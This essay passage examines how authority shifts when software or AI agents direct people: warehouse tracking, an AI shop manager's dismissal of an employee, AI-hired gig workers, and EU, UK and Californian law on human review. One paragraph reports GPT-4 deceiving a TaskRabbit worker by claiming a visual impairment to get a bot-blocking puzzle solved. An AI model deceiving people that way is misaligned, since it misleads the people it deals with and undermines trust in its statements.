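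Workers who get around a system can shift the burden to their colleagues. Pickers who received a route with widely spaced items sometimes logged out for five minutes, until the system gave the route to someone else, and then logged back in to get a better one. The system owner lost some control over assignments, but a colleague had to walk the longer route.

Most of these tricks help workers meet the target, so they leave the target in place. Cheon and Erickson compare them with the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed in a factory, where machine operators competed to beat their quotas. The games gave the operators some satisfaction and a sense of control, and gave their employer more output. Cheon and Erickson expect Amazon to tolerate many of the tricks for this reason. Amazon's tolerance seems less certain for tricks that raise a recorded rate without moving more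 goods.

Intermediaries can also depart from a system more openly. Kellogg and colleagues describe a police force that appointed intelligence officers to get patrols to follow the output of crime-prediction software. The officers began to direct patrols according to their own, largely subjective, interpretations of the output, and so gained influence over what it meant.

A telecommunications company introduced software that recommended which customers its sales staff should approach. The staff, who earned commission, often disagreed with its recommendations and could not see the reasons for them. They pretended to comply while relying on their own judgement. For a time, this gave them much of the effective authority, even though the software had formal backing. But their discretion depended on the company's willingness to keep employing people who used it, and the conflict ended when the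 company fired many of them.

Owners can also respond by changing the system. In *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues (2026) interviewed 37 managers at digital labour platforms about workers' resistance in food and grocery delivery. They argue that platforms continually adapt to workarounds, which can leave workers with less room to act. Platforms may learn from a successful trick where their rules are loose. Similarly, in research reviewed by Kellogg and colleagues, American airport security staff tried to avoid being seen, and their managers increased surveillance.

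Collective agreements can be open and still work. Drivers at the American delivery company UPS negotiated one through their union after the company began to collect detailed data from their vehicles and routes. UPS had a strong interest in the data because saving one minute per driver per day could be worth almost $15 million a year. According to Kellogg and colleagues, the agreement required UPS to make tracking explicit in drivers' contracts and barred it from tracking drivers without telling them or disciplining them based on data alone.

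The last condition gives a supervisor something to decide. If a record of a long stop is not enough to justify a penalty, someone has to look for other evidence and may discover that the road was closed. At Amazon, a worker had to hope for a manager who would ask about a gap and believe the answer. The UPS rule applies whether or not the supervisor is sympathetic, and a software update cannot remove it. The data can still determine whom supervisors investigate, so the company still influences which drivers come under suspicion.

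Such an agreement also requires workers who can bargain together. Cheon and Erickson found little collective action against the tracking system in Amazon's warehouses. They suggest that individual targets encourage workers to find their own tricks instead of acting together, and that the company's efforts to stop union organising may be another reason. Workers shared these tricks online with people at other sites, but the pace of work and the layout of the stations gave them little chance to talk to the person beside them.

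## AI agents that hire and direct people

An Amazon worker can explain a gap in the scanner data to a human manager, but employees at Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, send their explanations to Luna, an AI agent. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions, such as sending emails and spending money, and chooses each one based on the result of the previous one. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how well agents run businesses, leased the shop and opened it in April 2026. It gave Luna $100,000, a corporate card, email, a phone line and access to security cameras, and told it to make a profit.

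On 14 August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee for lateness, and called this the first known case of an AI boss firing a human. Journalists have quoted enough of the shop's logs for readers to follow the decision step by step.

### The dismissal at Andon Market

Luna had no rules for employees until Andon Labs asked whether the shop had any, according to a company post reproduced by The Indian Express. Luna then wrote a full handbook. Under its attendance policy, described in Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could bring a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to shorter hours or dismissal. Luna later lost track of the handbook and did not look it up for a long time. An agent that runs for months depends on saved notes such as this one because its model can process only a limited amount of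 text at once.

One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts and opened the shop 68 minutes late on a Sunday when working alone. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Luna logged only six of the 17 late arrivals. When the employee once promised to arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that it was "no problem at all", and the employee clocked in at 11:08. The policy counted only unexcused lateness, so an employee with messages like that could have argued that Luna had excused much of it.

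Months passed before Andon Labs' staff told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a verbal warning, because the file showed no earlier formal step, but said it was "ready to go further if you see cause I'm underweighting". A staff member replied that several conversations about the lateness had already taken place offline. The Indian Express quotes the rest of the message from a Time report, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026): "I want you to think about if this is really the right fit." Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, acknowledged to Time that this was "a leading question" that signalled the outcome he wanted.

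Luna then recommended dismissal, citing the lateness, breaches of the spending rules, ignored instructions and general unreliability. As an alternative, it offered a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, writes that Luna went through the process of informing the employee, so it is unclear whether Luna or a person told the employee.

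Andon Labs was the legal employer and held the formal authority throughout. Effective authority changed hands along the way:

| Step | Luna's part | Andon Labs staff's part | Effective authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance policy | Wrote the rules | Asked whether there were any | Luna, over what the rules required |
| Months of lateness | Excused it or left it unrecorded | Did not make Luna act | Luna, until staff stepped in |
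| Verbal warning | Proposed it | Pressed for something more | Staff |
| Recommendation to dismiss | Wrote it | Supplied new facts and a leading question | Mostly staff |
| Dismissal | Supplied the recommendation | Reviewed it and carried it out | Staff |

If the staff had not intervened, the employee would probably have kept the job longer. Luna had let the lateness continue for months and was just as lenient afterwards. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes a July incident in which an employee warned of a half-hour delay but opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged it as "no issue".

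Nobody outside Andon Labs knows whether its staff would have accepted a second refusal to dismiss if Luna had insisted on a warning. Petersson told Business Insider, as quoted by News Anyway, that the company would intervene against any unlawful or unethical decision by Luna, but had seen no need to in this case. That safeguard is meant for decisions that are too harsh, whereas the staff stepped in here because they thought Luna was too mild.

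The staff also controlled information Luna needed. Luna's handbook called for a warning in a first formal case of lateness and allowed dismissal for lateness after a formal warning. Luna had no record of the offline conversations, so one message from a staff member could change the penalty the handbook allowed. Luna may have applied its policy correctly both times. Accounts of the offline conversations differ. TechFeed says they included a written warning, while The Next Web reports that Luna itself had been issuing warnings for months. The log that Mint quotes contradicts The Next Web, because in it Luna notes that no formal step is on file.

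### A manager's name and the models behind it

Press reports also disagree about which model Luna ran on. The Next Web names Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was the model at the launch in April, according to SFist (2026). Andon Labs' post states that Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 when it recommended the dismissal. Andon Labs was in the best position to know, and The Next Web probably named the launch model. By the late opening in July, Luna was running Claude Fable 5, and a photograph with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows the name Claude Fable 5.2 on the shop's tablet.

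"Luna" is therefore more a role than a particular system. Andon Labs can change the model that fills it overnight, and the choice of model may affect who keeps a job. TechFeed reports that the company replayed the dismissal on seven models, three times each. Four models recommended dismissal every time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did. Three runs are too few to establish with much confidence how often a model recommends dismissal, since one that does so 80% of the time would do so in all three runs about half the time.

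The replays varied the model, so they test how much the choice of model mattered but not how much the staff did. To test the staff's influence, Andon Labs would have to keep the model fixed and vary the messages, leaving out the leading question in some runs and the offline conversations in others. The original log comes closest to such a test, because the same agent recommended a warning before the staff member's message and dismissal after it.

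The search for a replacement shows the division of authority more clearly, because Luna and the staff disagreed openly. Luna favoured hiring a candidate who had missed the first interview, as did the models in all 21 replays. When Andon Labs reminded the models of the dismissed employee's conduct, they asked for references first in 18 of the 21 runs. Luna could not reach any of the candidate's referees, ran a paid trial shift anyway and again recommended hiring. Andon Labs then required at least one reference. Nobody could obtain one, so the candidate did not get the job. Luna had done nearly all the recruitment work, but the owner's one-line rule decided the result.

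### How the label "AI boss" can hide people

The headlines revealed little about the staff's part in the dismissal. The entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (OECD, 2026), attributes the firing to the AI and does not mention any prompting by staff. The database labels the text as AI-generated and not an official OECD view. Two months before the announcement, Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the company's businesses ran with no human "decision-makers". Barmann thought people had led Luna to its decision, and called the shop a marketing tool.

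The label can shift credit or blame to a program for a choice that people largely made, the reverse of a moral crumple zone. A manager at an ordinary company who wanted to dismiss someone could keep asking an agent leading questions until it recommended dismissal, then present the recommendation as impartial. The worker would need the whole conversation, including the proposals the manager rejected, to discover what had happened. This part of the Andon Market story is public because journalists got the logs and Petersson answered their questions candidly.

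Luna had wide effective authority over routine matters, though its owner could take back any decision the owner cared about. The agent conducted about 20 job interviews, most lasting 5 to 15 minutes, and turned down computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience. *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, describes ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards and changing the staff schedule without prior human approval. According to the post, Luna refers broken tools and strategic questions to "the Board". The post is the agent's description of its own work, not an audit, but it fits the other reports.

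Luna's employees, by contrast, sometimes had very little authority, even over a sale. The Next Web reports that two visitors tried to buy something in June while Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not accept cash, a card or an online payment because nobody had authorised them to. The visitors then spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email.

### RentAHuman

Andon Labs guarantees the pay of Luna's employees, who can take a complaint to a known company. The software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched the website RentAHuman in February 2026, which lets an agent hire strangers for one task at a time. People register with their location, skills and price. An agent connects to the site through a programming interface or through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking language models to outside tools. It can search the profiles and book someone directly, or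 post a "bounty" and choose among the applicants. The client pays into escrow, and the site releases the payment after the worker sends proof of completion, such as a photograph.

Within weeks, the site showed hundreds of thousands of registered people and far fewer tasks. Registering is easy, so that number is better evidence of curiosity than of employment. Reece Rogers, a reporter at the magazine Wired, offered his services in February and received no bookings, even after he cut his price. He then applied for posted tasks, several of which turned out to be publicity for AI start-ups. One was to deliver flowers to Anthropic, supposedly as thanks from an agent, but it was marketing for a company.

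For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), Pulak Mehta collected 303 tasks from the site, recorded whether each had arrived through the website or a programming channel, and had two coders classify the contents. About a third, 99 tasks, came through a programming channel. The coders found six kinds of abuse, including fraud and impersonation, and the median payment for such tasks was $25. Mehta also tested simple screening rules on the same tasks. The rules flagged about one task in six, with a single false alarm, which suggests that the site could have caught many of the bad tasks with little effort.

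The one-third figure is the share of tasks that software posted, which may differ from the share that agents thought of themselves. A person may have written the task and used a script to post it, or may have told an agent to hire somebody. In other cases, an agent may have received a broad goal and worked out that it needed someone physically present. The posting could look the same in all three cases. The agent has effective authority over the hiring only in the last case, and even then its owner chose the goal and funded the account. Agents may also have thought of some of the tasks that people typed into the website.

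A 2023 test of OpenAI's GPT-4 raised the same difficulty. Researchers reported that the model had persuaded a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a visual impairment. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and relayed the messages, because the model could not browse the web. Agents in 2026 can exchange such messages without a person's help, though someone still has to decide what they may spend and whom they may contact.

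### Tasks split among several people

A person who takes a single errand from a marketplace may not know what it is for, whereas the shop manager who signed five dismissal letters knew that five people would lose their jobs. If one worker photographs a building, another collects a parcel and a third makes a phone call, each job looks ordinary. Together they could be part of a house purchase or a fraud, and only the client has the information to tell which.

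Organisations have long assigned work without telling the people who do it what it is for. During the Second World War, operators at Oak Ridge in Tennessee adjusted the dials of machines that separated uranium, and many learned the purpose of their work only after the bombing of Hiroshima. Keeping that secret took guards, passes and a closed town. A client on an online marketplace needs much less to keep a job's purpose secret, because strangers who accept a small job for a small fee don't expect an explanation. An AI agent can also write and coordinate many such jobs at once, which used to require human organisers who knew the plan and could have objected to it.

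Dividing a project into harmless-looking pieces can make people much less likely to refuse. Suppose a project needs ten people, and anyone who understood it would refuse with a probability of 30%. If the client asks exactly ten people and they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If each sees only one piece and refuses with a probability of 1%, the chance that all ten agree is about 90%.

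A marketplace makes refusal even less effective because the client can replace anyone who refuses. Even if everyone approached knew the full project, the client would need to ask only about 14 people on average to find ten who agreed. The four or so refusals would cause a short delay, but each person who refused would understand the project and could warn someone. When the client splits the task, hardly anyone refuses, and anyone who does has nothing definite to report. Splitting the task may therefore help the client more by preventing warnings than by making the work possible.

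These figures assume that an errand gives no clue to its purpose, but some errands do, and an experienced worker may find a request odd and ask questions. Marketplaces could help workers judge requests by showing who is responsible for a task and what it is for, although a dishonest client could give a false purpose. People who see an entire piece of work are better able to recognize harm. For example, in August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported that a software maintainer had rejected malicious code submitted by an AI agent.

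Ignorance also affects who is liable. Criminal law in many countries generally punishes serious offences only when the person knew or intended something about what they were doing. If someone uses an unwitting person to commit a crime, the doctrine of innocent agency treats the person who used them as the offender. This works well enough when a human organiser knows the plan, but there may be no such person if an AI agent devised it. The workers know only their own errands, the owner knows only the goal, and the program cannot stand trial. Prosecutors would have to show that the owner intended the result or, for some offences, recklessly ignored the risk of it. A civil claim may be easier to bring, because a court can find an owner negligent for giving an agent money and too little supervision.

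Hired people can still bear much of the risk, because they are at the scene and easy to find. In 2017, two women took part in the killing of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Malaysia. Both said that men had recruited them for what they believed was a prank video. They spent about two years in custody facing a possible death sentence. Prosecutors then withdrew the murder charge against one, and the other pleaded guilty to a lesser offence. Four North Korean suspects had left the country on the day of the killing. People organised that plot, but workers hired by an AI agent would be just as exposed, and might find it even harder to show who had instructed them.

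### Echoborgs

Workers can also speak for an agent in person. Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie, social psychologists at the London School of Economics, created what they called "echoborgs", people who speak words chosen by a chatbot. Their method came from Stanley Milgram, who in the late 1970s fed his own words to other people through hidden earpieces. By his account, teachers who interviewed boys aged 11 and 12 did not realise that a psychologist was supplying the boys' answers.

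In Corti and Gillespie's version, a participant talked face to face with a person wearing an earpiece. The researchers passed the participant's words to a chatbot and relayed its replies through the earpiece, and the wearer repeated them aloud almost immediately. Other participants exchanged text with the chatbot on a screen. The comparison shows how much a human body and voice matter when a program chooses the words.

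*A Truly Human Interface* (2015) reports three of these experiments. In one, participants knew that they might be dealing with a chatbot and tried to identify it. Having a person speak the chatbot's words did not make it more likely to pass as human, although participants rated it as more human-like. In another, participants had to judge whether their partner was producing a chatbot's words or only pretending to. Those who met an echoborg were more likely to think the person was pretending. The third gave participants no reason to suspect a machine. Most people who used the text screen sensed something robotic, but the vast majority of those who met an echoborg did not.

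Listeners' suspicions thus depended heavily on what they had been led to expect. The chatbots of the time often gave irrelevant or disjointed answers, which people who saw a human speaker apparently attributed to that person. Listeners would have fewer clues with current language models. A bank customer who asks a loan officer why the system refused them is in a similar position to the unsuspecting participants, except that the officer can choose to tell them where the decision came from, which an echoborg who follows the instructions cannot do.

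The experiments involved conversations in which participants had little to lose. They do not show that people would accept a dismissal or a refused loan more readily from a person reading out a program's words. They also do not show that the speakers had lost control of what they said. Every speaker could have taken out the earpiece, but unless the speaker mentioned it, the listener could not tell that the speaker had chosen to continue.

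### Office-holders who promise to follow a system

A politician can also publicly agree to carry out an AI system's decisions. In 2024, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a customised version of ChatGPT called VIC (Virtual Integrated Citizen) make the decisions. Miller would attend the meetings and sign the documents. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified voter could stand for office, and the ballot carried Miller's name. OpenAI shut down his first version of the bot for breaking its rules on political campaigning. Miller won about 3% of the vote in the August primary and did not reach the general election.

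If Miller had won, he would have held all the legal power of a mayor. No court would have forced him to keep his promise, and he could have overruled VIC at any time. He would also have chosen which documents to give VIC and how to phrase the questions. The staff member's message to Luna shows how much phrasing can affect the response. OpenAI, though unelected, would also have had some power, because it could withdraw or change the model.

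The Path to Rebirth, a small Japanese political party, planned to make an AI its leader. Shinji Ishimaru, a former mayor who had come second in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo, founded the party in 2025. He stepped down after it won no seats in that year's elections to the Tokyo assembly and the upper house of parliament. Koki Okumura, a doctoral student who researched AI, won the contest to succeed him in September. He announced that an AI would take over the leader's decisions and that he would act as its assistant.

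Okumura was nevertheless the party's leader in the ordinary sense, and members could hold him to account. He said that the AI would not dictate members' political activities and would focus on questions such as how to distribute the party's resources. When he announced the plan, he had not decided how or when the AI would start work. The party had no seats in either assembly, so it had no public power there to hand over. The plan concerned authority over a private organisation's money and support. Decisions about these matter to the party's candidates but do not bind anyone else.

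In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system depicted as a woman in traditional dress, as a minister for public procurement. Diella had begun earlier that year as an assistant on the government's public services website. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister and did not appoint the program to the cabinet, so the formal authority stayed with him.

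Effective authority over a tender would depend on how officials used the system. Someone has to write the requirements, decide how much price counts against quality, and enter the bids. An official who wanted a particular company to win could write requirements that only that company met, and even an impartial program would then choose it. Bidders who are told that a machine will judge them fairly therefore still have to trust the officials who run it. Albania's National Agency for Information Society, which developed Diella with Microsoft, also runs much of the state's computing and buys services through its own tenders. In December 2025, a court placed the agency's director under house arrest during an investigation into suspected tender-rigging. The suspicion is not proof of wrongdoing, and the case does not show that anyone manipulated Diella.

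## Legal tests of whether a person made the decision

The Albanian decree settled who held formal authority over Diella. Some other laws restrict a decision, or give the person it affects extra rights, if no human really took part in it. Courts that apply these laws have to decide whether someone who signed a letter or confirmed a software alert did enough to count as taking part.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

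Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. Losing a job easily meets that last condition. The article allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises them and protects the person's rights, or when the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

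If the shop's program emailed the five dismissal letters itself, the chain would need one of these exceptions, and each employee could ask how the program had ranked them. If a branch manager signs the letters, the chain can argue that the decisions were not solely automated and that Article 22 does not apply. The employees would keep the right to a copy of their personal data but could lose the right to an explanation. The word "solely" therefore gives companies a reason to add a manager's signature, even if the manager signs without reading anything.

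The EU's national data protection authorities tried to close this gap in joint guidelines finalised in 2018. Under the guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies a program's profiles "without any actual influence on the result", the decision is still solely automated. A reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

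This comes close to the counterfactual test. A manager who signs without looking would fail it, and one who regularly strikes out names would pass. The guidelines, which don't bind the courts, are less helpful about a manager who reads the scores, thinks for a minute and agrees with all five, because agreement leaves no visible influence on the result.

### When a score is already the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, asked whether the decision had already been made before any person saw the case. The dispute began when a lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad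 outline of its methods but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

That was an accurate description of formal authority. The Court nevertheless held that the score could itself be a decision under Article 22, after checking three conditions. There must be a decision, and the Court read that word broadly enough to include calculating a score. The decision must be solely automated, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was. It must also significantly affect the person, and here the Court relied on the referring German court's finding that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. Producing a score counts as an automated decision when the score plays "a determining role" in the granting of credit. The formal ruling, reproduced by the law firm Michalsons, applies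 when the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ would have no way to get an explanation of her score. SCHUFA would not have to explain it, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing. The bank would have to explain it only if its own refusal was automated, and even then it could not, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

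The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. An agency whose scores count as decisions therefore needs a legal basis before it starts scoring. The Court left it to the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, which the Wiesbaden court had already seriously doubted.

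Under this reasoning, the agency, which chooses the data and weights, makes the decision rather than the bank clerk. The reasoning is less useful for determining how the agency and the bank share control. Suppose a bank refuses everyone who scores below 90 and then lowers its limit to 80. An applicant with a score of 85 now gets the loan, although SCHUFA has changed nothing. By setting the limit, the bank's managers had effective authority over that applicant's case, even if no employee looked at the file. The Court did not need to apportion authority between the agency and the bank to answer the question about SCHUFA.

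The test also depends on evidence that may be weak. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out that the Court took the referring court's description of lending practice as given. The phrase "in almost all cases" describes how often the banks' decisions matched the score. Like an override rate, it doesn't show what the banks would have done without the score. The finding also concerns only low scores. Even where a low score determines a refusal, a high score may not determine an approval, because the bank may reject the applicant for other reasons.

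The SCHUFA judgment does not settle how far its reasoning applies when a single company both calculates and decides. The Court's argument about the gap in protection starts from a case with three parties, in which one firm calculates a score and another decides. In the shop, the chain runs the program and employs the manager who signs, so it can be made to explain both. A court might still treat the list as the decision because the list plays a determining role.

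In a later case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025), the Court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complicated formula is not enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the authority or court, which then weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

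### What made Uber's reviewers symbolic

Unlike SCHUFA, Uber had human reviewers, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to judge whether their involvement mattered. On 4 April 2023 the court decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against Uber and its rival Ola over what Turner (2023), a barrister, describes as opaque algorithms for managing, fining and sacking workers.

In one case, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers wanted to know why. Metikoš (2023) notes in a Dutch legal commentary that the right to useful information about automated decisions covers only the kind of decisions described in Article 22. The drivers therefore had to show that software had dismissed them to find out how it had done so.

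Uber replied that people had made the decisions. It said that two members of its risk team examined the case under internal protocols after fraud-detection software had been used, according to *Uber judgment*, an account by the law firm BDK Advokati. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the original trial, reports that both members had to agree before Uber deactivated a driver. The district court accepted in 2021 that this was human involvement.

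A rule that two people must agree can give strong protection, but this depends on whether they review the file. If each reviewer independently notices half of all false alarms, both miss the mistake and a wrongly flagged driver loses the account a quarter of the time. If neither opens the file, every wrongly flagged driver loses the account, even though the written procedure is the same.

The appeal court overturned the district court on this point. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the appeal, reports that the court found Uber had not shown that the reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act". It counted against Uber that the reviewers worked in Kraków and had no personal contact with the drivers, who had no chance to give their side. Uber also gave no examples or figures for cases in which its team had temporarily blocked a driver, talked to them and then decided, and it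 had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had.

Uber had also named a team, described a manual investigation in every case and required two people to agree, but this was not enough because it showed only that a procedure existed. The distance between Kraków and the drivers probably would not have been decisive by itself, since a reviewer can telephone someone in another country. It mattered more that no reviewer called the drivers, because a driver might have explained that a passenger had asked for a detour, which reviewers could not have known from the software's records alone.

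The court based its ruling on what Uber failed to show. Some of Uber's reviewers may have worked conscientiously but kept poor records, and the court had no measurement of how often their judgement changed the result. Putting the burden of proof on Uber made sense because only Uber could produce the records. But other companies can also learn from the ruling what to put in their files, and a company could train its reviewers, log one telephone call per case and still deactivate the same drivers.

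There was less human involvement to assess in the dispute over fines. In 2021 the district court had already found that Ola's automatic deductions from drivers' pay fell under Article 22, since no person took part in them. When nobody reviews a deduction, a court still has to decide whether it affects the driver enough for Article 22 to apply.

The drivers who won against Uber gained information rather than their accounts back. The appeal court ordered the company to give them the personal data behind the deactivations so that they could check whether the decisions were accurate and lawful. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), an entry in an EU agency's database, notes that the court rejected trade secrets as grounds for withholding relevant explanations. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied in the case of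 two drivers, and the drivers' union, ADCU, reported the penalty in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*.

A newer Dutch claim concerns decisions that no person reviews. In Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation alleges that Uber breaks Article 22 by letting software set drivers' pay for each trip and choose who is offered it. If a court agrees, Uber could not solve the problem by having employees sign off on the decisions, because they could not review each offer in the seconds a driver has to accept it.

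### Which rules apply in December 2026

Lawmakers have since written several rules that say more about the person in the middle. Some of them do not apply yet.

| Rule | Operative words | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No decision "based solely on automated processing", with exceptions | Has applied since May 2018 |
| EU Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | Decisions to suspend or end an account "shall be taken by a human being" | Member states must have national laws by 2 December 2026 |
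| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Systems must be such that they "can be effectively overseen by natural persons" | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for workplace systems |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Solely automated means "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision" | In force since February 2026 |
| California, SB 947 | An employer "shall not rely solely on an ADS" to discipline or dismiss | Signed on 30 September 2026, applies from 1 July 2027 |

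The Platform Work Directive covers companies such as Uber that organise work through an app, and its rules on algorithms protect self-employed workers as well as employees. The rules apply to software that makes or supports decisions, so a platform cannot avoid them by having someone approve the output. Platforms must employ enough people to oversee the software and give them the competence, training and authority to override it. The directive also protects these people from dismissal or discipline for overriding it. Workers can ask the platform to review a decision, and it must give them a reasoned written reply within two weeks.

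The directive requires a human being to take the most serious decisions but does not define what taking a decision involves, which leaves room for argument. Uber said in 2021 that human beings had taken its decisions. A national court could draw on the Amsterdam judgment to interpret the directive's requirement.

A directive also takes effect through national law. If a country misses the deadline, its drivers generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, although its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible. Some drivers in the EU may therefore not have the new rights when the December deadline arrives. Employees of the retail chain do not get them at all, because the chain is not a digital labour platform.

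Article 14 of the AI Act would apply to the chain's scoring program because the Act classifies systems used to decide on promotion or dismissal as high-risk. It requires developers to design these systems so that an overseer can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. They concern what an overseer is able to do, so a company could comply even if a manager signed a particular list without reading it.

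The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision, and anyone applying it must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The test seems to fit the shop well, since the program profiles forty employees and the manager adds a signature. But companies may now generally make significant decisions by software alone if they tell the person, let them make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A British employee might therefore find it easier to show that the manager's part was meaningless, but gain less by doing so.

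California's law sets more detailed requirements for the reviewer. According to its text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the output or other material, such as personnel files, managers' evaluations and interviews with witnesses. If they cannot corroborate the output, or find it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employee must receive a separate notice stating that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the result.

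Corroborating a decision is easier than making one. Suppose the shop manager confirms from the attendance records that the third person on the list was late 14 times, as the program recorded. This supports the output, but it doesn't show that lateness deserved so much weight, or that this employee should rank below the sixth. The employee would also need the weights and other people's scores to check the ranking, but the law entitles them only to ask for a description of their own data.

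The burden of proof is more helpful to workers. Once someone has shown that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on it or that it followed the rules. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. An earlier version would also have let workers sue for damages, but the legislature removed that right. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so one violation for each of the five letters would cost the chain $2,500. Courts can also grant injunctions and other relief.

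The law does not define "solely" or "primarily". The law's author, quoted by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, said it would ensure that businesses "do not rely entirely on robo bosses", which suggests a modest aim. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) compares the law with a bill that the governor vetoed in 2025, which would also have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments, and independent contractors as well as employees.

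### Shadow directors

Company law has dealt for much longer with people who control decisions that others sign. In the UK, the Companies Act 2006 defines a shadow director as "a person in accordance with whose directions or instructions the directors" of a company "are accustomed to act". A shadow director may hold no post and attend no meetings but can still owe duties to the company. A court can disqualify them from running companies or, in some cases, make them contribute to the company's debts if it fails.

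The word "accustomed" makes this a good description of effective authority, because a court looks at what the board habitually did, whatever the organisation chart showed. In *Secretary of State for Trade and Industry v Deverell* (2000), the Court of Appeal considered two men who had presented themselves as advisers to a failed travel company. It held that the purpose of the law was to identify people with real influence over a company's affairs. Advice could amount to a direction, and the influence did not have to be hidden or cover everything the company did. It was also not always necessary to show that the board had surrendered its own judgement.

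A court could find a pattern of direction and compliance where a board follows an outsider's instructions every month, even if the board might have reached the same decisions alone. This makes the test easier to meet than the counterfactual one. The test is somewhat imprecise because its purpose is to attach responsibility to whoever gives the instructions. The directors also remain answerable for what they approved. Article 22, by contrast, sorts decisions into those that are solely automated and those that are not.

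Suppose that each month a program sends the retail chain's board a plan listing which branches to close, and the board has approved every plan for three years. The board appears accustomed to act on the program's output, but the program cannot be a shadow director because the definition requires a person. In English law, a person can be a human being or a company, and software is neither. A judge also could not disqualify the program, and it has no money to contribute to the creditors.

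The people behind the program may fit the definition better. If a large investor sets the program's targets, changes them when it dislikes the plans and expects the board to approve the results, the investor is giving instructions through software. It should matter little that they arrive as a ranking of branches instead of a telephone call. A vendor that sells the same planning tool to 300 retailers is a weaker candidate. It may not know that the plan exists, so it is hard to say that the vendor directed this board. The Act also provides that giving advice in a professional capacity does not by itself make the adviser a shadow director, and a vendor would probably argue that its service is similar to such advice.

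If the program learned from past closures to select branches with older staff, and the investor, vendor and board did not know this, then no person gave that instruction. The directors had formal authority and would still be legally responsible for approving the closures, though they may have understood very little about the decision.

The doctrine does not cover the branch manager, who is not a director. By analogy, though, employment tribunals could ask whose instructions the chain's managers are accustomed to follow when they dismiss people. If they follow those of the personnel department, which sets the weights, an inquiry into an unfair dismissal should start with that department.

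### Green's objection to human review

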